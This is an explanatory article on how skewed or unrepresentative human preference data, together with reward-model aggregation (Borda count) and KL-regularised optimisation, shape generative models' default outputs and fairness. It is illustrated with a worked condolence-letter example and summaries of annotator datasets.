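# Effects of unrepresentative user-preference data on the outputs and fairness of generative models

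## How a generative model learns what users are likely to want

A generative model is a computer program that produces text, images or video in response to a request. Developers train these models partly on human judgements. People compare outputs and pick the ones they like, and training makes similar outputs more probable. Far fewer people supply these judgements than use the model, and the two groups may want different things. Research on the consequences draws on machine learning, statistics and social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision.

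Two people might ask a chatbot, in the same words, for a short letter of condolence to a colleague whose mother has died. One hopes the letter will speak of prayer and of the mother being at peace with God, while the other wants no religion in it, but neither says so. The model's letter will either suit one of them better than the other or be too bland to suit either very well. Which of these happens depends largely on training that finished before either person made the request.

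### From predicting text to recording preferences

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a developer adjusts a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of tunable numbers, until it predicts the next word or piece of a word across an enormous body of text. The resulting base model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 completed "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush's name, then continued with text about executive orders, online gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3, a model with further training, gave the name and the dates of Bush's two terms, then stopped.

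Pretraining already biases the condolence letters a model writes, because the web contains letters of every kind but not in the proportions people want. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, repeats a warning from Bender and colleagues that web participation, data collection and filtering all favour views that are already dominant. Even a model that reproduced the web perfectly would make a poor assistant. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) points out that a model should contain the knowledge that half of people hold some misconception, but should not assert the misconception half the time. Developers therefore need a way to select among the outputs a base model can produce, and for matters of taste and tone they use preference data.

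Preference data are records of which outputs people chose, rated or corrected, and developers use them to train or select a generative model. A record usually contains a prompt, two outputs and a mark for the preferred one. Some interfaces offer a five-point scale with a tie as the midpoint, while Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale, which rules out ties. According to Lambert, developers commonly discard the strength of the preference and keep only which output was preferred. Ordinary use also generates records, such as a thumbs-up on a chatbot's reply or a user's pick among the images that the image generator Midjourney returns for each request. A comparison only shows which output a person preferred among those they saw. For example, if an annotator (a person who makes such judgements) sees two secular condolence letters, her choice reveals almost nothing about her view of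 religious ones.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against treating annotators' recorded preferences as ground truth, since annotators judge under instructions, in a cultural context and often in a hurry, and reasonable annotators disagree. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022), which describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, reports that annotators agreed with one another about 73% of the time. To save money, OpenAI had only one annotator judge most comparisons, so the data for those comparisons could not show whether another annotator would have chosen differently.

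Some preference data now come from other language models acting as judges. Lambert reports that these synthetic data perform about as well as human data in academic work, but that leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, and outsiders do not know the proportions of each in the latest models. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) observe in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* that machine judges shift the decisions from many data contributors to the judging model and the people who write its instructions, so the question of whose preferences count remains.

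### Reward models, RLHF and DPO

Nobody can rate every output that a model generates during training, so developers train a second model to stand in for the annotators. This reward model takes a prompt and an output and returns a single number, a prediction of how much people will like the output. Most developers fit it with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952:

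P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two outputs. Equal scores give a probability of one half, a gap of 1 gives 0.73, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding ten points to every score does not change it. Training adjusts the network until the formula assigns high probability to the choices people made in the recorded comparisons.

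Suppose 70 of 100 annotators prefer the secular condolence letter to the religious one. The best-fitting gap between the letters' scores is the natural logarithm of 70/30, about 0.85 points in favour of the secular letter. The gap accurately records the split for this pair, but not who the other 30 annotators were or that they would like a different letter from the rest. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes the general point that pooling comparisons from many evaluators does not uncover a neutral "human preference", because the resulting score also depends on the sampling and on how the training objective combines the answers.

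Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, uses those scores to change the generative model itself. Ouyang and colleagues set the pattern that others followed. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked between four and nine outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers used these rankings to train a reward model. Finally, GPT-3 generated new answers, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm made high-scoring answers more probable. Annotators preferred the outputs of a model trained this way with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

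RLHF normally includes a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, and the size of that penalty matters a good deal for the two letter writers. Rafailov and colleagues give the ideal solution, in which the trained model's probability for an output is proportional to its starting probability multiplied by exp(r/β), where r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. If the starting model writes the secular and the religious letter equally often, the trained model writes the secular letter 70% of the time with β at 1, which matches the annotators, and 97% of the time with β at 0.25. This invented example shows how a sizeable minority can almost disappear from the output even when the reward model has its share exactly right.

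Direct preference optimization (DPO) removes the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula above to find the reward for which a given trained model, with a given starting point, would be the ideal solution. That reward is β times the logarithm of the ratio between the new and old probabilities, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference in reward between two outputs for the same prompt, so the extra term cancels and the model can be trained directly on the comparisons. Training raises the probability of each chosen output and lowers that of each rejected one, with larger adjustments for pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round. DPO is simpler to run, and developers adopted it widely from late 2023. It changes little for the letter writers because it relies on the same comparisons and the same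 Bradley-Terry assumption, so a skew in the sample still reaches the generative model, though without first passing through a reward model's score.

Developers now combine these methods with others, notably reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer. Such checks work for mathematics, but not for questions such as whether a condolence letter should mention God.

### What it means for a model to have a prior

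In statistics, a prior is the set of probabilities someone assigns to the possibilities before seeing the evidence in a case, and a posterior is the revised set afterwards. A professional letter writer might start by assuming that seven in ten customers want a secular letter. If a customer then mentions that the woman who died sang in the parish choir for forty years, the probability that this customer wants a religious letter rises by an amount given by Bayes' rule.

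A model's preference prior is the distribution of user preferences implicit in the model before a user has stated any. Its default output is what it produces without information about the particular user's preference. The default reveals only part of the prior, because it is a single letter while the prior covers many possible preferences. Two models could both write secular letters by default, one with a prior of 55 to 45 in favor of secular letters and the other 95 to 5. A user who asks for something else might quickly notice the difference, which users happy with a secular letter would never see.

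A network contains numbers that turn a prompt into probabilities for the next piece of text, not a table of users with an entry reading "70% secular". In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) describe the prior they recover as a summary of a model's behaviour rather than an object stored inside it, and they do not assume that the model performs Bayesian inference. They treat a model's relative probabilities for a set of answers as the sum of the prior (a constant shared by all prompts), the evidence in the particular prompt, and noise. To test the method, they asked small models from Google and Meta how far a cipher had shifted each letter along the alphabet, but gave them random strings, for which all 26 shifts were equally plausible. The recovered priors were far from even, and each model had its own pattern.

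*Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) reports that every model tested leaned toward heads when asked for a coin flip in 50 different wordings. In *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) chained GPT-4's inferences so that its answers settled toward its prior, and found that this prior roughly resembled human priors about everyday quantities.

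These experiments show that researchers can recover a stable prior from a model's behaviour alone. However, none of them measured a prior over user preferences, and a bias toward heads is very different from a bias toward secular condolences. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) argues that a Bayesian description can help explain a system that only roughly approximates Bayesian inference, and that the system's departures from it are also informative. So if a model writes secular letters when it has no information, and needs strong evidence before it writes a religious one, it is fair to describe it as having a secular preference prior, whatever its internal computation.

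### Whose preferences the data should represent

A secular default is skewed only relative to a particular population. The target population here is the people whose preferences the model is meant to serve, and a sample of annotators is representative if it contains preferences in roughly the same proportions as that population. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, use "target population" for the annotators themselves, and count the step from sampled annotators to a broader population of users among the generalisations that a learned preference model has to make. An unrepresentative sample causes harm at that step.

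Statistical methods cannot determine who belongs in the target population. Ouyang and colleagues list the organisation that trains the model, the customers who build products on it, the end users of those products, and the wider public affected by them. They concede that their contractors, mostly English speakers, did not represent all these people. They also found that annotators who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT about as often as those who had. This is decent evidence that the model had not merely fitted the quirks of particular individuals, but weaker evidence about the preferences of people unlike the contractors.

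A larger sample does not help if it draws on the same sort of people. If half the target population wants religious letters but only a tenth of annotators do, recruiting a hundred thousand more such annotators gives a more precise estimate of a tenth, when the correct figure is half. Matching annotators to the population on age, sex and country may not be enough either, because people of the same age, sex and country can still want different letters.

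It therefore helps to distinguish preference minorities from demographic minorities. A preference minority consists of users whose preferences are uncommon in the data or the population, whatever their demographic group. For example, a man who belongs to the largest ethnic, religious and language group in his country is in a preference minority if he wants a condolence letter in comic verse, because that is how his friends have always written to each other. A Sikh woman in a small English town belongs to a demographic minority, but if she wants a brief, warm, secular letter, the model's default suits her because most annotators choose that kind.

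The two problems often overlap because some preferences are much more common in some groups than in others, but a remedy for one may not help with the other. Ouyang and colleagues suggest giving more weight to annotators from a minority group when a text affects that group disproportionately. That could help members of the group whose shared preferences were missing from the data, but it wouldn't help the man with the comic verse. Ziems and colleagues note that developers sometimes personalise a model by supplying the user's race or gender as a stand-in for their preferences, which can produce stereotyped results. The Sikh woman, for example, could get a letter full of religious language she never wanted.

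Developers sample some people's judgements, and training turns the sample into a preference prior. A user who dislikes the default then corrects it, perhaps by asking for "something more spiritual", but the model's response still depends partly on its prior. The user sends the resulting letter, rewrites it by hand or abandons it, and the record of that may enter the next round of training. Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, a set of teaching materials, describes a similar loop with an imaginary assistant for people who review scientific papers. A senior professor with time to spare writes long reviews, so the system collects more data from him and serves him better. A postdoc who writes her reviews at midnight gets poor suggestions and stops using the tool, so the next version learns even less about what she needed.

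## Who supplies preference data and whose preferences go unrecorded

Preference data may omit people's preferences because no developer hired them to rate answers, because they used the model but never rated its answers, or because none of the answers they saw was the kind they wanted. Even a recorded rating may differ from the one the same person would give a week later. These problems have different causes, so fixing one may not fix the others.

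### Who gets hired

The best-documented pools of annotators are among the oldest. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) surveyed what five large developers had published about their annotators. The annotators Anthropic used in 2022 came from Mechanical Turk and Upwork, two online marketplaces for freelance work. All of them lived in the United States, about 68% were White, roughly 80% were 45 or younger, and more than 70% had a degree. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) add that the pool contained 115 people, 28 of whom supplied most of the judgements in a dataset of more than 160,000 comparisons.

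About 40 contractors supplied preference data for OpenAI's InstructGPT. Some 53% lived in South-East Asia and 17% in the United States, three quarters were under 35, and 90% had degrees. But their location is a poor guide to their preferences, because OpenAI chose them partly for how well they agreed with its researchers about which texts were sensitive and which answers were better.

Developers now disclose much less. Chalkidis found nothing about annotators' backgrounds in the documents for OpenAI's GPT-4 and its successors up to GPT-5 (released in August 2025), Alibaba's Qwen models, or Google's Gemma models. In its documents for Claude 3 and 4, Anthropic says only that outside companies recruit and manage the workers. Meta reported collecting about 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2 but did not give the number of annotators. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether the annotators for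 these later models resemble those of 2022.

Openly released datasets make it easier to see who supplies preferences. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes an NVIDIA dataset of over 40,000 comparisons by more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions. In the general subset, the part closest to a request for a condolence letter, 57.3% of annotators lived in the United States, 16.9% in the United Kingdom, 10.8% in Canada and 2.8% in India. The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand together accounted for 89%. In the programming subset, by contrast, 19.9% of annotators lived in India and 15.4% in Egypt. The dataset therefore reflects Indian views on well-commented code far more than Indian views on how to console a colleague.

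The United States has about 4% of the world's people and India about 18%. Population is only a rough measure, since chatbot use varies widely between countries and the general subset contained only English requests. Still, a gap this large is hard to justify for a model meant to serve the whole world.

NVIDIA's procedure then removed much of the disagreement that such a large pool of annotators could have recorded. Three to five people judged each pair of answers on a scale from −3 to 3. The researchers kept the three judgements that agreed most, and dropped the pair if even those three lay more than two points apart. Suppose three of five annotators clearly prefer a secular condolence letter and the other two just as clearly prefer a religious one. The rule keeps the three matching judgements, so the dataset records a unanimous preference for the secular letter. If there are only three annotators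 and they split two to one, the rule deletes the comparison. This is sensible for computer code, where the dissenting annotator has often missed a bug, but on matters of taste it removes minority preferences from the data.

Recruiting a balanced pool of annotators is also difficult. For Community Alignment, a dataset of comparisons from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, Zhang and colleagues at Meta gave a data-labelling company targets for age, gender, education and ethnicity. They wanted the annotators to resemble each country's users of generative AI, but had no figures on those users' ethnicity, so they used the census or the nearest substitute. The pool missed the targets by a wide margin. In India, 69% of annotators were men and only 4% were 55 or older. Older annotators struggled with the software and needed help by video call.

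A second round of recruitment and an algorithm that selected balanced subsets fixed most of the skew in age, gender and ethnicity, though the subsets leave out almost two fifths of the annotators. Education stayed skewed, with between 74% and 82% of each country's full pool having completed post-secondary education, no improvement on Anthropic's 2022 pool. Every annotator also needed some English, because the instructions were in English and quality checkers read explanations in English. That requirement probably excluded many of the people whose preferences a multilingual dataset is supposed to capture.

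The American subset shows that matching people on demographics does not guarantee matching them on preferences. In the full American pool, 32.8% of people leaned left and 16.8% leaned right. In the subset balanced on age, gender and ethnicity, the gap was wider, at 33.7% to 14.5%, because the subset was not balanced on politics.

The table compares these datasets with PRISM, which Kirk and colleagues released in 2024 after asking 1,500 people to talk to language models about their values. The HelpSteer3 figures come from Wang and colleagues, and the rest come from Zhang and colleagues.

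| Dataset | Annotators | Comparisons | Not in English | People judging the same prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (2022) | 115 | 169,352 | 0% | 1 |
| PRISM (2024) | 1,500 | 27,172 | 1% | 1 |
| HelpSteer3 (2025) | over 6,400 | 40,476 | 20% | 3 to 5 |
| Community Alignment (2026) | 3,603 | 233,319 | 66% | at least 10, for 2,582 prompts |

### Who clicks

Paid annotators judge the responses a developer assigns them, but users of a deployed model give feedback only when they choose to. Suppose 800 of a chatbot's 1,000 conversations leave the user satisfied. If 2% of satisfied users click thumbs up and 20% of dissatisfied users click thumbs down, the developer receives 16 thumbs up and 40 thumbs down. Approval appears to be 29% when it is 80%. Statisticians call such data "missing not at random", which means that whether a value is recorded depends on the value itself.

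Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, tested how large this error can get and whether statistics can repair it. The two researchers, who work at Cisco, started from UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 scored answers from 1 to 10, and counted a score of 7 or more as a satisfied user. They then simulated users who click selectively, and tried to recover the true rate of satisfaction from the clicks alone. When satisfied and dissatisfied users responded equally readily, the plain average of the clicks was 2.5 percentage points off. It was 18 points off when dissatisfied users responded up to 3 times as readily, 36 points at up to 10 times, and 43 points at up to 30 times. (The abstract gives the range as 25 to 43 points, but the results table starts at 2.5.)

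More elaborate statistical methods did not solve the problem. When dissatisfied users in the simulation were up to 10 times as likely as others to respond, a standard method of reweighting the clicks was still off by 25 points. A model that estimated satisfaction separately for each topic was off by 26 points, and the true value fell outside its stated margin of error in all 50 repetitions.

In the example above, the developer sees 56 clicks, 16 of them positive, and cannot tell from the clicks alone what share of users is satisfied. The counts fit 80% satisfaction if 2% of satisfied users and 20% of dissatisfied users respond, but they fit 29% satisfaction equally well if both groups respond at a rate of 5.6%.

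Morandi and Viswanathan got much closer to the true rate by giving a model outside information about how people respond. They assumed that roughly 7% of satisfied users click and that dissatisfied users are about 2.5 times as likely to, and they allowed both figures to vary somewhat. The error then stayed between 4 and 13 points at every level of bias. Considerable uncertainty remained. In the main test, the true rate was 62%, and the model's 95% interval ran from 38% to 72%.

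The outside knowledge in this test was unusually good, since 7% is exactly the average response rate that the simulation gave satisfied users. The authors argue that any operator can read such figures off a dashboard, but I doubt it is that easy. A dashboard shows thumbs up as a share of all conversations, which is 1.6% in the example. To convert that into a share of satisfied users, the operator would have to know how many users were satisfied.

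The study concerns satisfaction and did not examine whether people with different tastes click at different rates. If they do, the feedback would overrepresent the tastes of those who click more. For example, users who dislike religious letters and complain about them would count for more than users who dislike secular letters and quietly rewrite them.

People also give feedback in words, by asking for a change or saying thank you. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled every user turn after the first in about a hundred real conversations from two public collections. Complaints, corrections and rephrased requests were common, especially later in a conversation, and praise was rare. In WildChat, a collection of everyday use, 85 of the 86 turns from the fifth onward contained feedback. People who gave up after the first answer leave no such feedback,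 so the corrections come only from those who continued the conversation.

The rare praise is also an unreliable guide. Liu and colleagues found that the prompts that drew praise were slightly more toxic than average, and that some users praised a model for complying with an improper request. However, they identified praise with an automatic detector, and in their own test only 61% of the turns it flagged as feedback were actually feedback.

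Developers can learn preferences from what users do, such as copying an answer, instead of asking for feedback. In *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) assume that users copy an answer when they both like it and are inclined to act on it. People often copy a good factual answer into their notes but rarely copy a reply from an open-ended conversation, however much they liked it, so a missing copy does not necessarily mean that the user disliked the answer. Someone who asks for a condolence letter will probably copy it, while someone who talks to the model about her own grief probably will not copy the reply. If a reward model were trained only on copies, its data would contain much less about her preferences.

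Copies are ambiguous in the same way as clicks. A copy rate of 8% could mean that 80% of users liked the answer and 10% of those copied it, or that 20% liked it and 40% of those copied it. Wang, Yang and their co-authors propose a method that estimates liking and the inclination to copy together. They prove that the method is unbiased if these estimates are correct, but their experiments used simulated copying, so its accuracy with real users is still unknown.

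### What is on the menu

When people choose between two secular condolence letters, their choice cannot show whether they wanted a religious one. To see how often models' answers leave such gaps, Zhang and colleagues had the polling company YouGov recruit 15,000 people, 3,000 in each of five countries. Each country's sample matched its population on age, gender, education and region, and the American sample also matched on race. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as a request for productivity tips or for help in talking to one's mother. Every prompt came with four answers: the default answer from Meta's Llama 3.3, a balanced one, and two that expressed opposite values.

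Most of the prompts varied along one of two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, such as religion, family ties and deference to authority, to secular-rational values. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress autonomy, tolerance and a say in decisions. A secular-rational or self-expressive choice scored 1, a balanced choice 0.5, and a traditional or survival-oriented choice 0. Each person's score was the average of their choices' scores.

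People differed a great deal within each country, but the five countries looked similar to one another, so quotas by country would do little to capture this kind of variation.

The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 models, most of them current in early 2025, and used GPT-4o to compare each answer with the balanced one. GPT-4o's labels matched the researchers' own in 80% to 91% of cases. In English, nearly every model's answers were secular-rational and self-expressive on average, and these matched only 41% of the human preference scores. This tendency was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved toward traditional and survival values.

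Zhang and colleagues calculated the 41% figure by taking the lowest model score on each dimension and counting the people who scored at least that high on both. The figure describes people's average leanings, not the share who would be happy with a model's answer. The researchers also excluded every case in which a participant picked the default Llama answer, because this answer usually gave one side two of the four options. Participants picked it 61% of the time in the United States, about half the time in Italy and France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India. When the researchers included those choices, scores shifted toward self-expression, but a substantial group in every country still leaned toward survival values, and people remained evenly spread between traditional and secular values.

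Most preference datasets offer people a choice of answers sampled independently from one or more models. When the researchers sampled four answers this way, the set included at least one traditional answer for only 15% of prompts and at least one survival-oriented answer for 30%, on average across the models. If every answer had the same chance of being traditional, that chance would be about one in 25, since 1 − 0.96⁴ is roughly 0.15. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of words more random, did not reliably make the values more varied, because different words can express the same values.

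The researchers got much better results by asking a model to write all four answers together and telling it that they should represent diverse values. This is negatively correlated sampling, in which one kind of answer in a set makes another of the same kind less likely. Coverage rose to 60% for traditional values and 53% for survival values, although the instruction mentioned neither. Community Alignment uses this method, with one default answer added to the first set in each conversation.

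A further experiment separates the effect of the candidate answers from that of the annotators. The researchers kept PRISM's prompts but replaced its human annotators with a GPT-4o judge that always picked the answer closest to a chosen value. They trained Llama models on those picks and measured how often the trained model beat the original on that value, with 50% meaning that training had no effect. When the target was traditional values and the training method was DPO, the smaller Llama model scored 49% with candidates sampled independently from one model, 56% with PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 earlier models, and 81% with candidates that one model had written together. PRISM's designers took unusual care over recruitment, but a model could learn little from the dataset's candidate answers even when the judge always picked the most traditional one.

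The same judge picked the answers and graded the results, so the experiment shows that a model can learn these values from a more varied set of answers, but not that traditionally minded people would like what it writes. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that they tested the remedy on only two dimensions. Asking for diverse values is unlikely to produce a condolence letter in comic verse, for example, because wanting one is a matter of taste rather than values.

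### Whether a rating records a preference

All of these datasets rest on the assumption that someone who rates an answer has a preference about it. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this is often false. They draw on decades of survey research, beginning with the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people gave nearly random answers when interviewers repeated a political question months later. Some respondents have no opinion and answer to be cooperative. Others form an opinion on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, and would form a different one on another day.

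Some PRISM annotators rated nearly identical exchanges more than once, which makes it possible to check their consistency. In 136 of 683 such pairs, or about 20%, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One annotator rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 inconsistencies in which the prompt and answer were exactly the same. They judged that 25 reflected no real preference, 14 a preference that the annotator had constructed on the spot, 4 a mistake such as careless reading, and one a genuine view that had not yet settled.

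Unstable ratings of a greeting do little harm, but ratings of serious subjects are unstable too. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were, one annotator rated a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor 100, the maximum, and rated a differently worded request for much the same thing 0. Across three pairs of prompts with equivalent meanings, 16.7% of annotators' paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

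The more consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful than the less consistent half did. In samples as small as those developers typically use, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

An annotator who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so the scale itself may explain part of the link between consistency and severity. Filtering for consistency could then remove lenient people along with careless ones, and the evidence does not establish that the filtered verdicts are the true ones. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in consistency, so filtering could shift the pool's opinions without changing its demographics. They leave open whether filtering produces better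 reward models.

Consistency checks also don't detect when annotators understand the question differently. When comparing two condolence letters, one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Each can apply their own reading consistently, and the dataset will record a disagreement about which letter is better even though they were answering different questions.

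A "representative" sample of annotators can therefore match the population on every census category and still leave preferences unrecorded, because the options offered omit what many annotators want or a filter discards the judgements of those who disagree. Giving an under-represented group extra weight cannot recover preferences that its members had no chance to express. No sampling method can settle whether annotators should mirror the population, which is a question of fairness. Zhang and colleagues use the word "representative" carefully, applying it only to the YouGov survey, which also matched people on education and region, and calling their subsets of Community Alignment annotators "balanced".

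## How reward learning turns a skewed sample into a skewed model

A reward model gives each response one score, even when the people who judged the responses disagree. The way training settles their disagreement amounts to a voting rule. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) makes the general point that a loss function, the measure of error that training reduces, acts as a rule for combining preferences even when its designers did not mean to choose one.

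### The voting rule inside a reward model

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved in *Understanding Hidden Context in Preference Learning* that RLHF implicitly combines people's preferences by Borda count, which scores a candidate by how well it does against all the others rather than by how many people rank it first. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof of a version of this result. They define a response's Borda score as the probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers it to a randomly chosen candidate response to the same prompt, and show that the Bradley-Terry model ranks responses in exactly the order of their Borda scores.

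The theorem covers one prompt at a time. It assumes unlimited comparisons, so the observed win rates equal the true ones. It also assumes that both responses in a comparison are drawn independently from the same pool of candidates, and that the reward model can give each response any score without affecting the scores of the others.

The proof rests on what happens when training finishes. Training raises a response's score as long as the formula predicts too few wins for it, and lowers the score as long as the formula predicts too many. At the best fit, every response y therefore satisfies

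Borda(y) = average over candidates z of 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_y − r_z)))

The right-hand side rises with r_y, so a response with a higher average win rate must have a higher score.

Suppose a model can write three condolence letters: a secular one, one with a single line of prayer, and a sermon with a page of scripture. Sixty percent of the annotators are secular and rank the letters in that order. The other 40% are religious and rank the prayer letter first, the sermon second and the secular letter last. Annotators always pick the letter they rank higher, and all three letters appear equally often in the comparisons.

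| Letter | Wins against secular | Wins against prayer | Wins against sermon | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secular | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Prayer | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Sermon | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The secular letter would win a majority vote against either of the others, but the reward model ranks the prayer letter first because everyone prefers it to the sermon, which raises its average win rate. The best fit puts the prayer letter 0.31 points above the secular one, which implies that 58% of people prefer it, when only 40% do. The formula cannot match all three win rates because it gives each letter a single score.

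If the secular-minded group grows to 70% of annotators, the secular letter averages 70% and the prayer letter 65%, so the secular letter moves into first place. Changing the mix of comparisons can also change the ranking, even if the annotators stay the same. If the sermon makes up a share d of the candidates, the secular letter comes first only when the secular-minded group's share of annotators is larger than (1 + d)/2. That threshold is two thirds when the three letters are equally common. It falls to 55% when only a tenth of the candidates are sermons, and the secular letter then ranks first with a 60% secular-minded majority.

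Near-duplicates matter for the same reason. If the pool contains three paraphrases of the sermon and one copy of each other letter, the threshold rises to 80%. The sermon's frequency therefore determines which of the other two letters wins, even though nobody in the example ranks the sermon first. Halpern and colleagues point out that language models produce such near-duplicates all the time, so the scores can depend on how many paraphrases happen to be in the data.

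Sampling skew comes from an unrepresentative sample of annotators, while aggregation skew comes from the rule that combines their preferences and can occur even if the sample is perfectly representative.

The prayer letter is a defensible winner, since everyone ranks it first or second. A Borda count tends to favour such compromises. The classic objection is that it can also favour bland responses over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike. The effect of the extra sermons is harder to defend, because it is unrelated to anyone's preferences.

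Developers can also change the voting rule without intending to. Many keep only the majority verdict on each comparison and discard the split as noise. Halpern and colleagues explain that this produces the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many head-to-head majorities they win. In the example, the secular letter wins both of its contests and comes first. Without this cleaning, the same 60% and 40% of annotators put a prayer letter first.

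Other set-ups combine preferences by other rules. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that RLHF follows pairwise majorities when a single evaluator labels each comparison. *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks* (Vojnović, 2026) studies agents that each train a model on their own preferences while observing one another. If the agents use a shared average of their models as the starting point and compare new responses with a fixed set, they settle on the response with the highest weighted sum of rewards. If they instead compare new responses with one another's pooled responses, the outcome depends only on their pairwise preferences.

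### DPO and a survey about electric cars

DPO has no separate reward model, but it still combines preferences by Borda count. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) proved that the higher a response's Borda score, the higher DPO sets its probability relative to the starting model. The proof assumes unlimited data and candidates drawn from a fixed distribution. They compared this ranking with one based on average reward across all users, which, unlike the Borda ranking, does not depend on the candidates in the dataset.

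In one example, two groups of equal size disagree about which of three responses is best. Neither group likes the third response best, but raising its share of the candidates from 2% to 4% changes which response DPO ranks highest. More data would not prevent this, because the theorem already assumes unlimited data.

To look for the same effect in real opinions, Shirali and colleagues used a Pew Research Center survey in which 5,101 people said how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. Republicans made up 45% of respondents, Democrats 48%, and people who leaned toward neither party 7%. The researchers used the share of each group that chose an answer to estimate how much that group valued it.

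When all answers were equally common among the candidates, the Borda count ranked "not too likely" first, although each group ranked it only second or third. The average reward was highest for "not at all likely", the first choice of Republicans and the second choice of people who leaned toward neither party. Shifting a fifth of the candidate mix from some answers to others changed the Borda winner.

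The example shows only what the theorem predicts, because nobody trained a model on these answers. The estimates also treat each political group as one person who answers at random with fixed probabilities. An answer's reward therefore reflects how many members of the group chose it, which is a poor guide to how strongly any of them felt.

The researchers also chose this example because the rankings differed. They report that the Borda count and the average reward agreed in most cases, possibly because the groups often answered alike. Across 1,519 questions from 19 Pew surveys, a different mix of candidates could change the Borda ranking for 306 questions and the top answer for 136, or 9%. For half of the 306, shifting less than 23% of the mix was enough. Aggregation skew therefore seems to be a problem for a minority of questions, mainly those on which groups disagree.

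A test with a language model suggests the effect can be modest. Shirali and colleagues relabelled about 160,000 comparisons as if they came from three types of user, who preferred long, short and medium-length text, and trained Llama-3-8B on them. Ordinary reward learning matched the average reward on 89.6% of test pairs, and DPO matched it on 67.4%. Training only on labels on which all three types agreed, which in theory recovers the average reward, raised both figures by 4.3 points. Most of DPO's errors remained, so the voting rule was probably not their main cause.

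### How optimization enlarges a majority

Reinforcement learning then changes how often the model writes each letter. Recall that in the ideal solution, a letter's probability is proportional to its probability under the starting model (also called the reference model) times exp(r/β), where β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from that model. If the reference model writes letters A and B equally often, its probabilities cancel, and the odds of A against B are exp((r_A − r_B)/β). When a share p of annotators prefers A, the Bradley-Terry formula fits a gap of ln(p/(1 − p)) between the scores. Substituting this gap gives

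odds of A against B = (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

With β at 1, the model writes each letter as often as people prefer it. A smaller β raises the odds to the power 1/β, which enlarges the majority. At β = 0.2, the power is five. If 55% of the target population prefers the secular letter, the odds rise from 1.22 to 2.73, and 73% of the model's letters are secular. If a skewed sample puts the preference at 75%, the odds rise from 3 to 243, and 99.6% of the letters are secular.

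| Share of annotators preferring A | Share of outputs that are A, β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 73% | 88% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 88% | 98% |
| 75% | 75% | 90% | 99.6% | 99.998% |

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) derives the same relationship and reports that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. At β = 0.1, a preference shared by 80% of people would account for 99.9999% of outputs.

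The odds of 243 to 1 against a religious letter are the product of a factor of 2.7 from amplifying the true 55% majority and a factor of 89 from amplifying the sampling error. In this example, 45% of the population wants a religious letter. The model would write one 27% of the time if trained on a perfect sample, but only once in 244 letters if trained on the skewed one.

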